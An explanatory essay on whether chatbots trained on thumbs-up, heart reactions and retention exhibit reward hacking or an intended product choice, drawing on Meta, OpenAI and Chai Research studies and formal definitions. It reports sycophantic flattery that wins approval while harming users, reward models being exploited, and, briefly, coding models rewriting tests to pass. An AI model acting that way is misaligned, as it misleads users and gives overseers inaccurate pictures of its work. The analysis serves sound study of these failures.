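# Chatbots trained for user approval and engagement: reward hacking or product choice?

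## How approval and engagement become training targets

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and the characters on companion apps run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. After initial general training, developers adjust these models so that their answers suit users. Some developers do this partly with data on what users like and how much they use the product, such as thumbs-up ratings, heart emojis, conversation length or the share of users who come back. The resulting chatbots sometimes flatter users or encourage them to depend on the chatbot more than is good for them.

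Some people call such a result reward hacking, which means roughly that a system scores well on its training measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to track. Others say the chatbot is working as intended, because the company chose to please its users. Which description fits a particular chatbot depends a good deal on what measure the company used and at what stage of development it was used.

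### From a language model to a chatbot

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a model to predict text across a very large collection of documents. The model that comes out can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it does not reliably answer questions or hold a conversation. A further phase, post-training, turns it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days, sets out this phase in plain terms. The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of good responses, which people or existing models have written. Then comes reinforcement learning, a loop with these steps:

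1. The developer gives the model a prompt, and the model writes responses to it.
2. A scoring system rates each response.
3. The training software changes the model slightly, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The loop runs over many prompts, and nobody has to specify a trait such as warmth or deference. If warm answers score slightly better than blunt ones on average, the model gradually becomes warmer, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

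The score in step 2 is the reward signal, and developers often combine several. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The signals can favour different answers, so their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Adding a signal for user approval reduces every older signal's share of the total, even if the older signals don't change.

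People cannot read and rate every response in a loop of this size, so developers train a reward model, which is a model that predicts the score. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta built one for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compare two responses and pick the more engaging one. The reward model *r* gives a number to each response *y*, in light of the conversation so far *x*, and training adjusts *r* to make this quantity small:

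−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Meta's team also trained simpler models to predict ordinary users' reactions, such as the chance of a thumbs-up, from the conversation and the latest response. Both kinds of reward model predict what people will favour. If those predictions are consistently wrong in some way, training can raise the score by exploiting the error.

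### What the numbers measure

Most of these numbers are proxies, meaning that developers optimise them in place of something harder to measure, such as whether a conversation did the user any good.

An approval signal is a user's explicit reaction to a response, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a choice between two answers. Engagement is how much people use the product, and companies measure it in ways that can give different results. Nie and colleagues separate "breadth", the average share of periods within a test in which a user engages at all, from "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. An update that drove away casual users but kept devoted ones could therefore raise depth while lowering breadth. The Chinese company MiniMax, which makes the role-play app Talkie, found a similar difference. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes session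 duration as a good predictor of satisfaction and the number of turns as a weaker, noisier one.

Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) counts users as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after first using Meta AI, while the companion-app company Chai Research has typically looked at day 30. Unlike a thumbs-up, which is a judgement on one response, a return visit may reflect habit, usefulness, loneliness or the lack of a better app.

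Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that a chatbot gives because it pleases the user, not because it is warranted. It can raise approval directly. A user who is told that a plan is excellent has a reason to give a thumbs-up immediately, but may learn only much later that the plan was bad, and the rating does not capture that.

### Four routes from a metric to a model

A company can use a user metric as a reward in training. Meta's researchers trained a reward model on Love reactions, and OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for a 2025 update that it later withdrew. This puts strong pressure on the model, because each round of training pushes it towards whatever raises the predicted reaction.

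Nie and colleagues experimented with predicted user reactions and judged them unsuitable as direct rewards because of how people use the feedback buttons. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor gives higher scores to long answers than to useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the predictor learns to score flattery highly. A related failure had already hurt one of their releases. A reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, but with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team then capped such win rates at 65% because it thought a higher figure probably reflects errors in the reward model.

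A gentler way to use the same predictions is to filter sampled answers. The chatbot drafts several answers, a reward model ranks them, and the software keeps the best. If this happens while the user waits, the underlying model doesn't change. If it happens beforehand, the developer can fine-tune the model on the winning answers, which gradually trains the filter's bias into the model. Meta's team settled on this arrangement for its predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation. A filter can only choose among answers that the model already produces. With four drafts per message, a kind of answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries is available to select in about one message in 250. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning loosen that limit because the kinds of answers selected in one round become more common in the next.

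A company can also use the metric to choose which finished model to release. It usually does this with an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, OpenAI narrowed many candidates for one update to a handful, and one stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. At Meta, Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests on each new model, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and 7 of the 8 models they deployed after the public launch raised engagement. They also used such tests to choose between two reinforcement learning algorithms, and adopted the one whose model had 1.52% more engagement breadth.

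In this last case engagement shaped the model without being a reward. It could hardly have been one, because training software cannot trace a user's return visit back through the model's arithmetic. Selecting among trained models does not require that. Suppose a company trains ten candidates with no engagement signal, and they happen to differ in how freely they praise users. If praise brings users back, a test that measures return visits will tend to pick one of the more flattering candidates, and the next ten will start from the winner. After several rounds the product flatters more than it did, though the reward signals contain nothing about retention. If the company then said it had not trained on retention, the statement would be true but misleading.

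How common this is outside the companies that have published their methods is harder to establish. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that retention and engagement are probably the main metrics in A/B tests of chatbots generally, because how much a chatbot helps users is harder to measure and less directly connected to quarterly earnings. This is an argument from incentives, though the reporting on OpenAI describes one case that fits it. Selecting models by A/B test is slow, since each test takes a week or more and compares a few candidates, while reinforcement learning compares thousands of responses. But A/B tests measure how real users respond, so they reveal some errors that a reward model misses, as happened with Meta's twelfth version. If a company trains on thumbs-up data and then judges the result by thumbs-up counts, however, whatever behavior the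 training exaggerated will tend to score well in the test.

Finally, a product team can adopt a metric as its target, which may then affect the chatbot without any training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a New York Times account of a goal, set in the autumn of 2025, to raise ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target can influence which features get staff and which updates get released. At Elon Musk's company xAI, it may also have influenced the written instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk repeatedly championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings. They also obtained the instructions for the company's AI companions, one of which told the chatbot to expect the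 user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", while another told it to add a fun question if the conversation stalled. The article relies on two people for its account of the metric and on source code for the instructions. It presents both as parts of one push for popularity, but cites no document showing that the metric shaped the instructions.

A company's public statement of its targets can be consistent with several of these routes. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. These statements do not conflict, but they leave open whether retention serves as a reward, a test or a figure on a dashboard.

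### Chai Research's early choice of engagement

Chai Research was one of the first companies to openly choose engagement as a goal. Its app lets people talk with chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that later systems have far surpassed, but the study remains useful because its method is simple and its numbers are published.

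Hiring people to rank responses is slow and expensive, so the team took labels automatically from what users did. One label marked a response as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages; a threshold of two worked best. Another marked a response as bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different answer. The team trained a small reward model on these labels, using a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. Without changing GPT-J itself, they had the chatbot draft four answers to each message and showed the user only the one the reward model scored highest.

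The summary of results at the head of the paper is that A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users showed conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The detailed results are less tidy. The largest gain in length that they contain is about 54%, and part of that came from swapping in a different chatbot. The retention figure comes from a separate thirty-day test of three filters, each against a chatbot with no filter:

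| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues call conversation length a proxy for engagement, and describe retention as the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise. In their data, the filter that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest gain in retention. The filter that avoided unsatisfactory answers barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many additional users as the first. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact size of the gap is unclear, but the results do not support the idea that longer conversations simply lead to higher retention.

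The length metric counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few conversations on the app were so long that the average would not stabilize. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer and 1.2% had more than 500. The limit excluded these very long conversations, where one might look first for signs of dependence. The study also did not measure users' wellbeing, so it does not show whether the people who came back were better off for doing so.

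In a later paper from the company, *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the metric, defining engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. They call this their main objective function but still describe it as a proxy, and they remark that retention may not perfectly match the metrics of true interest. In their experiment, three fairly small models took turns at random within a conversation. Over thirty days of A/B testing, this mixture had higher engagement than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The component models already used Chai's reward-model filter, but the evidence for mixing them came from users' behavior in the test.

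Chai was not unusual in judging models this way. MiniMax says that, "like much of the industry", it relied on user lifetime, session duration and conversation turns in A/B tests until mid-2024. Those tests often took a week or more, so its developers built a faster automatic evaluation, in which models play out long conversations and a scoring model looks for errors. For training, they collect signals from annotators standing in for users. They filter these signals first because models trained on raw signals, whether likes or session time, tended to overfit to controversial or clickbait-like content. Meta still stated the goal openly in 2026, when Nie and colleagues defined theirs as improving engagement breadth and depth. Over their fifteen versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which they count as an improvement. Annotators' choices, filters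 and A/B tests all affected those versions, so the figures cannot show which of them made the characters more positive.

### Two readings of a flattering chatbot

Suppose a user describes a business plan with an obvious flaw, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. One interpretation is that the developer wanted helpful answers and used approval as a proxy for helpfulness, but the model learned to win approval in other ways. OpenAI described its withdrawn update in these terms, as behaviour that was "not intended". The other interpretation is that the product works as intended. The developer wanted users to feel good and come back, which praise achieves, and was never concerned about the flaw in the plan.

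The transcript fits both reward hacking and product choice because flattery raises both user ratings and return visits. The newsletter Platformer reports a study in which users gave higher ratings to chatbot responses that endorsed their behaviour, trusted those chatbots more, and said they were more likely to ask them for advice again. The researchers wrote of "perverse incentives". If that finding holds for ordinary use, a company that wants honest advice but trains on thumbs-up data could end up with much the same model as a company that wants only return visits. The transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but the answers that lost out in training, the scores, the rival versions in the A/B test and the reasons for choosing the metric are in the company's files.

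Knowing which metric a company chose helps distinguish reward hacking from a product choice, but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI presents return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, which makes retention a proxy for help that can fail. Meta's team, by contrast, stated that it wanted engagement. Yet it treated a predictor that rewards flattering goodbyes as open to reward hacking, because a pleasant farewell can earn a thumbs-up without making the character any more engaging. Such flattery would be a failure even for a company whose declared aim is to keep people talking.

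## Deciding whether the result counts as reward hacking

Deciding whether a chatbot's behaviour is reward hacking means comparing the score that training raised with a goal that the score was supposed to serve. Researchers make this comparison in several ways, and people also disagree about whose goal to use for a commercial chatbot. An example with invented numbers helps clarify both problems. A company trains a plain chatbot on users' approval. Training first produces a warm model and, if it continues, a flattering one.

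| Model | Approval | Retention | User benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Warm | 66 | 43 | 53 |
| Flattering | 72 | 45 | 41 |

The figures show the percentage of responses that users like (approval), the percentage of users who come back (retention), and the percentage of responses that leave the user better off, according to reviewers who know how things turned out (benefit). All three are higher for the warm model than for the plain one. The flattering model has higher approval and retention than the warm one, but its benefit is 12 percentage points lower.

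### Definitions that turn on the designer's intent

The older definitions refer to what the designer wanted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and could collect the full reward by switching off its vision. They call this reward hacking, an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They distinguish it from a negative side effect, as when a robot that earns reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way. The robot completes the task, but the designer left the vase out of the reward. Both are accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour.

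Whether the flattering model counts as reward hacking depends on what its company wanted. If the company wanted good advice and used approval to measure it, the model's praise is like the robot disabling its vision, because it earns approval without giving good advice. If the company wanted users to return and they did, the worse advice looks more like the vase, a side effect of pursuing the intended goal. If the company wanted flattery itself, the result was not an accident, because the model did what the company intended.

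Another of their cases is closer to chatbots. An advertising system counts clicks to find out which ads are most useful, and it shows popular ads in larger type. Larger type attracts more clicks, so an ad with a brief burst of popularity can stay on top indefinitely, and the clicks stop measuring usefulness. This is a failure because the designers wanted to know which ads were useful. It would be much less of a failure if they had wanted only clicks.

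In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for much the same thing as reward hacking. They define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues remark that this is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a way to do what the reward specified, but a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks. They also describe a traffic system that could satisfy users, and so earn high reward, either by giving useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Similarly, a chatbot that gets users used to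 praise may change what they approve of, and approval scores would not distinguish this from giving more useful answers.

Later definitions also refer to intent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes loopholes that let a system get "more reward than intended". According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a reward is misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences, and reward hacking means gaining high reward by exploiting that mismatch. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as one of proxies that people later realise were poorly designed. That description is awkward to apply to commercial products, because a company may notice a flaw only after customers complain, or may have known about it beforehand and gone ahead anyway.

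### Definitions that compare two scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the designer's intent with a second reward function, the "true" reward. Write P for the proxy and R for the true reward. A policy π is the rule by which a system chooses what to do, which for a chatbot means the model, and J(π, P) is the average total reward that π earns under P. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

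J(π, P) < J(π′, P) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if at least one change of model would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Approval and user benefit are hackable because moving from the warm model to the flattering one raises approval from 66 to 72 and lowers benefit from 53 to 41. Approval and retention are unhackable on these three models because the models rank in the same order on both.

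The definition covers what could happen, so approval and benefit would still be a hackable pair if the company stopped training at the warm model, even though nobody would have suffered as a result. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even when the only reversals involve behaviour that training would almost never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that discovery too low.

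Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every small variation on it. In that case, if a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same score, the two must rank all the policies identically. They call such rewards equivalent. Equivalent rewards cannot be hacked, because hacking needs a pair of policies that the two rewards rank oppositely. The paper's abstract leaves this case out, and gives the impression that one of the two rewards must give every policy the same score.

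*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises the result differently, as showing that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. That is too narrow, since adding a fixed bonus to every response changes no ranking and is not a change of scale. The summary also leaves out finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved nearly the opposite. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

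The difference between finite and continuous sets matters to a company that can show different versions to different users. Suppose it gives the flattering model to a random 55% of users and the plain model to the other 45%. Average approval is then 0.55 × 72 + 0.45 × 60 = 66.6, and average retention is 0.55 × 45 + 0.45 × 40 = 42.75. Giving everyone the warm model yields 66 and 43. The mixture does better on approval and worse on retention, so the two metrics are now a hackable pair, even though they put the three models in the same order. Skalse and colleagues use mixtures of this kind in the simplest version of their argument. Another weakness of the definition is that it counts a trivial reversal, such as this quarter-point loss in retention, the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could ignore differences below some margin.

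*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes a definition meant to pick out the serious cases. Such a definition has to exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the true goal, the true reward would fall, but few people would call that hacking. The definition also has to specify how bad the outcome must be. Laidlaw and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing against a base policy, which is either the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward or the behaviour from which the developer collected data to learn it.

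First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the base policy does:

E[ (P − J(π_base, P)) / σ_P × (R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] = r, with r > 0.

Here J is a weighted average per step, E is the average over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for P earns less true reward than the base policy:

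J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The first condition requires data on individual responses, so the table of three models is not enough to test it. Suppose that users like 60 of 100 responses from the plain model, and that 36 of those 60 benefit them, as do 14 of the other 40. Liked responses are then beneficial 60% of the time and the others 35%, which gives a correlation of about 0.24 between approval and benefit. Approval is therefore a weak but real proxy for benefit. The flattering model also meets the second condition, because its benefit of 41 is lower than the plain model's 50, so it counts as reward hacking. The warm model does not count, because its benefit is 53.

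Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In one, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic, which normally goes with shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on it sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's level. For a language model, the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

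### When the metric is the whole goal

If the company wants only approval, P and R are the same function. They cannot rank two models in opposite orders, and a model that scores highest on P cannot do worse on R than the base policy. The flattering model therefore gives the company what it wants, and it is not a case of reward hacking under either formal definition. The same is true if the company wants something else that always ranks models as approval does.

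This removes the gap between metric and goal, but the reward model may still differ from the metric. Exploiting a reward model's errors, as Meta's twelfth version apparently did, is reward hacking even if the company cares only about the metric.

Few companies have only one goal, however, so it is more useful to ask how much weight each goal gets. Suppose the company in the example cares about retention and also values each point of user benefit at *w* points of retention. The warm model is then worth 43 + 53*w* and the flattering model 45 + 41*w*. If *w* is below 1/6, the flattering model is worth more, so the company got what it wanted, and its goal ranks the three models exactly as approval does. If *w* is between 1/6 and 5/9, the company would be better off with the warm model but still prefers the flattering one to the plain one. Approval and the company's goal are then a hackable pair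 under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but there is no hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Above 5/9, the flattering model is worse for the company than the plain one, and the two definitions agree again, as long as approval correlated with this combined goal to begin with. A company can care about its users in all three ranges, so knowing that it did is not enough to decide whether the result counts as reward hacking.

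### The company's goal, its published rules and the user's interest

Outsiders can't easily see which goal a company actually pursues. Some companies state it openly, as Chai Research and Meta did with engagement. With others, outsiders have to infer it from targets and release decisions, and different teams may give different answers. If retention is the goal in the example, the flattering model isn't reward hacking under either formal definition, because its retention of 45 is the highest of the three.

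Published rules are easier to check. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. The February 2025 version of the Spec included the rule "Don't be sycophantic", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, treats the update as a clear breach and describes sycophancy as prohibited. OpenAI used slightly weaker wording, saying that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy.

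OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a part of the Spec headed "No other objectives", which states an intention to optimise for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that its goals are aligned with the user's, because people who get real help will subscribe long term. In terms of the formal definitions, OpenAI is predicting that retention and user benefit rank models in the same order. The prediction holds for the plain and warm models in the example but fails for the flattering one. It may hold for most real updates too, but a company would have to measure benefit separately to find out. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was improving how it measures long-term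 usefulness, beyond whether the user liked an answer in the moment.

Published rules have some drawbacks as the reference goal. They change, so a reviewer needs the version in force when the company trained the model, and should not judge a 2025 update by a passage that may have been added later. They also describe what a company is aiming for, so some breaches are to be expected. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec "a north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. A breach is reward hacking only if the reward encouraged it, not if the model broke the rule because training never covered the situation.

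A rule against sycophancy raises a problem under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because users may like the slightly flattering responses best even among those from the plain model. Approval would then correlate negatively with compliance from the start, so it could not count as a proxy for the rule. Training on approval would still produce breaches, but by this definition they would not be reward hacking, because the company would have chosen a reward that opposed its own rule.

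The remaining candidate is the user's interest. Using it gives the clearest verdict in the example, because the flattering model benefits users less than the plain model does. But if the flattering model's benefit were 51 instead of 41, with everything else unchanged, the result would count as reward hacking under some definitions but not others.

| Reference goal | Designer's intent | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
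|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | No, if the company wanted returning users however it got them | No, same order as approval | No, 45 is above 40 |
| Rule against sycophancy | Yes, if the company meant the rule | Yes | Only if approval tracked compliance at first |
| User benefit, flattering model at 41 | Yes, if the company aimed at benefit | Yes, 41 is below 53 | Yes, 41 is below 50 |
| User benefit, flattering model at 51 | Arguable, even with that aim | Yes, 51 is below 53 | No, 51 is above 50 |

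(For Skalse and colleagues, "yes" means that the company's choice of the flattering model over the warm one is a reversal of the kind they define.)

With a score of 51, the flattering model is slightly better for users than the chatbot the company started with and slightly worse than the warm model the company passed over. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares it only with the starting chatbot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a stricter comparison to define a related term. A reward is misspecified if the policy that is best by the proxy scores lower on the true reward than the best achievable policy. Approval is still misspecified by that test when the flattering model scores 51, because the warm model scores 53.

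The choice of base policy can also reverse the result. If the company had already released the warm model and collected its approval data from that model's users, the baseline would be 53, and a score of 51 would count as reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes another baseline, the value that people would attain if nobody deployed the system. The paper uses it to separate harmful from beneficial performance, not to test for reward hacking, but a company might well appeal to something like it. If people without any chatbot would score 38 on the same scale, the original flattering model, at 41, would leave them better off even if it counts as reward hacking.

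All of these comparisons also use averages. A score of 51 could mean that the flattering model helps nearly everyone a little, or that it usefully encourages many people and seriously harms a few. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not distinguish these cases. Someone worried about a small group of vulnerable users would need to measure benefit for that group.

### Whether the term needs a developer who wanted something else

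On one view, reward hacking occurs whenever training makes responses more likely because they score well, even though they are bad by some other standard, regardless of what the developer wanted. This view has some merit, because the training software runs the same way whatever the company wants, and the formal definitions don't mention a developer.

But training works by the same mechanism when it succeeds. The process that taught one system to flip a block also taught the Go program AlphaGo the famous move that surprised experts and helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. Deciding which results are failures therefore requires a standard from outside the mechanism. In the formal definitions, that standard is the true reward, which somebody has to choose.

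A defender of the mechanism view can correctly answer that some faults can be identified without knowing what anyone wanted. If a reward model predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up and users give one half the time, the reward model is wrong. This is a good reason to compare predictions with real reactions. But the argument does not apply to the flattering model, whose users really do like its responses 72% of the time.

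A second use of the term also gives the mechanism view some support. People often say a coding model is reward hacking when a user asks it to make a program pass its tests and it rewrites the tests. They can judge this from the conversation alone, because it shows both the task and the shortcut, and the intention the model failed to serve is the user's. However, a conversation alone doesn't reveal the misspecified rewards discussed so far.

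Flawed training rewards and cheating on tasks often occur together, since rewarding a model for passing tests may teach it to rewrite them. But either can occur without the other. A model may cheat on tasks it can't solve honestly because it learned persistence from sound rewards. A flawed reward may also teach a chatbot to flatter users, which usually involves no cheating on a stated task. A user who describes a business plan, for example, hasn't set a test that the chatbot could rig. Calling the flattery reward hacking doesn't imply that the chatbot wants approval, since training may only have made flattering responses more likely.

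A second view counts the behaviour as reward hacking only if the developer would have preferred a reward that did not favour it. This view fits *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and most of the older definitions, but it seems to treat indifferent developers more leniently. If a company that wanted good advice and a company that never cared released the same flattering model, only the first company's model would count as reward hacking, although the users of both would be equally badly served.

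This objection isn't serious, because a company can be at fault even when the result isn't reward hacking. The indifferent company can't use the excuse that its training went wrong. The distinction also affects how to fix the problem. The first company needs only a better measure of advice, but a better measure would change nothing at the second unless that company also changed what it wanted, or somebody made it change.

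What a developer "would have preferred" still needs care, because almost any company would prefer a harmless product if it could have one without giving anything up. Even the indifferent company would probably take a model with the flattering model's retention and the warm model's benefit. A fairer test is whether the company would have accepted the actual tradeoff, which in the example is 2 points less retention for 12 points more benefit. If it would have done so had it seen the figures, it has a claim that approval misled it. That claim is much weaker if the company saw the figures and kept the flattering model. The view therefore depends on evidence about the company's decisions, which is usually private, and on what the company knew when it made them.

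Some would avoid this by always judging a chatbot by the user's interest. They would argue that a chatbot presents itself as an assistant, and the person it is supposed to assist is the user. Researchers already reason this way in other fields. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a system controls insulin doses for people with diabetes. The proxy reward gives priority to the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from about −73,000 to −599,000. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking without considering whether some insurer might have been content with the savings. Judging by the user's interest is also practical, because outsiders can study whether a chatbot benefits its users without seeing the company's files.

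The main weakness of judging reward hacking by users' welfare is that it treats every profitable harm as a technical failure. A casino that tunes its slot machines to keep people playing is pursuing the objective it intended, and calling its success a hack would hide the fact that someone chose it. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also gives an odd result under this standard, because it requires the metric to be correlated with users' welfare. A company with so little regard for its users that it picked a metric unrelated to their welfare could not be accused of reward hacking against their interest.

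The user's interest is also hard to measure without using another proxy. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train directly on the large one because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. Long-term reviews of users' lives would be better evidence than a reward model, but they are slow, and people disagree about what makes a life go well.

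Defenders of this view can fairly reply that many companies have publicly adopted the user's interest as their goal. OpenAI, for example, writes that it optimises for user benefit, so judging its models by user benefit applies the company's own stated goal. In such cases, the second and third views largely agree. They disagree about companies that openly want engagement. If a chatbot from one of those companies harms its users, it is more accurate to say that, and to keep "reward hacking" for results that also defeat the company's purpose. A critic can still use the term more widely by naming the goal and the baseline. Other people can check the claim that "training on approval made the chatbot worse for its users than the version it replaced" without guessing what the company had in mind.

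## Separating wanted effects, costs and exploits in Meta's Love-reaction training

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes three versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions. Meta gave the versions to different groups of users and published enough figures for outsiders to compare them. The versions trained on hearts received more of them but also changed in other ways. Meta's researchers welcomed one change, tolerated others as drawbacks, and called one reward hacking.

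### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can hold a finger on a response and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, but at Meta's scale that is plenty of data, and a heart is clearly positive. The researchers also wanted a signal linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they used a regression to check whether Love reactions had this link.

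The regression related users' reactions on their first day to their retention in days 8 to 14, controlling for other differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent that day. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that a user comes back divided by the chance that the user doesn't.

| First-day signal, 10 percentage points higher | Odds ratio for retention |
|---|---|
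| Share of hearts | 1.08 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Share of thumbs-down | 0.93 |

Meta chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link to retention, but the link is modest. If 40% of users normally come back, the odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 1.08 gives 0.72, which means 41.9% of users come back, or about two more in every hundred.

A rise of 10 percentage points is also enormous for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives. The largest gain in Meta's later live test was 0.028 points. If the regression counted hearts per response, a gain of that size would correspond to a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of retention. Training for hearts would produce even that small rise only if hearts cause people to return. People who like Meta AI probably both give more hearts and come back more often, so training a chatbot to collect more hearts might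 not affect retention.

### How hearts became a reward

The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so the model had enough positive examples to learn from. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Nearly all responses get no heart, including good ones, so a 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the response.

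P[Love] was good at predicting Love reactions. Given one response that had received a Love reaction and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users.

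The reward model was much worse at recognising a good answer. It could hardly tell factual responses from non-factual ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone or style. It sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this penalty, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. Many high-scoring responses were farewells, and one published example ends with "know you're loved".

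Meta's main training started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four drafts and learned from the one a reward model scored highest. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Helpfulness, safety and Love each had their own reward model and set of prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

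Adding Love cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% in the baseline to 54% (0.7 out of 1.3) in the aggressive version. Some loss of helpfulness was therefore likely even if earning hearts didn't conflict with being helpful.

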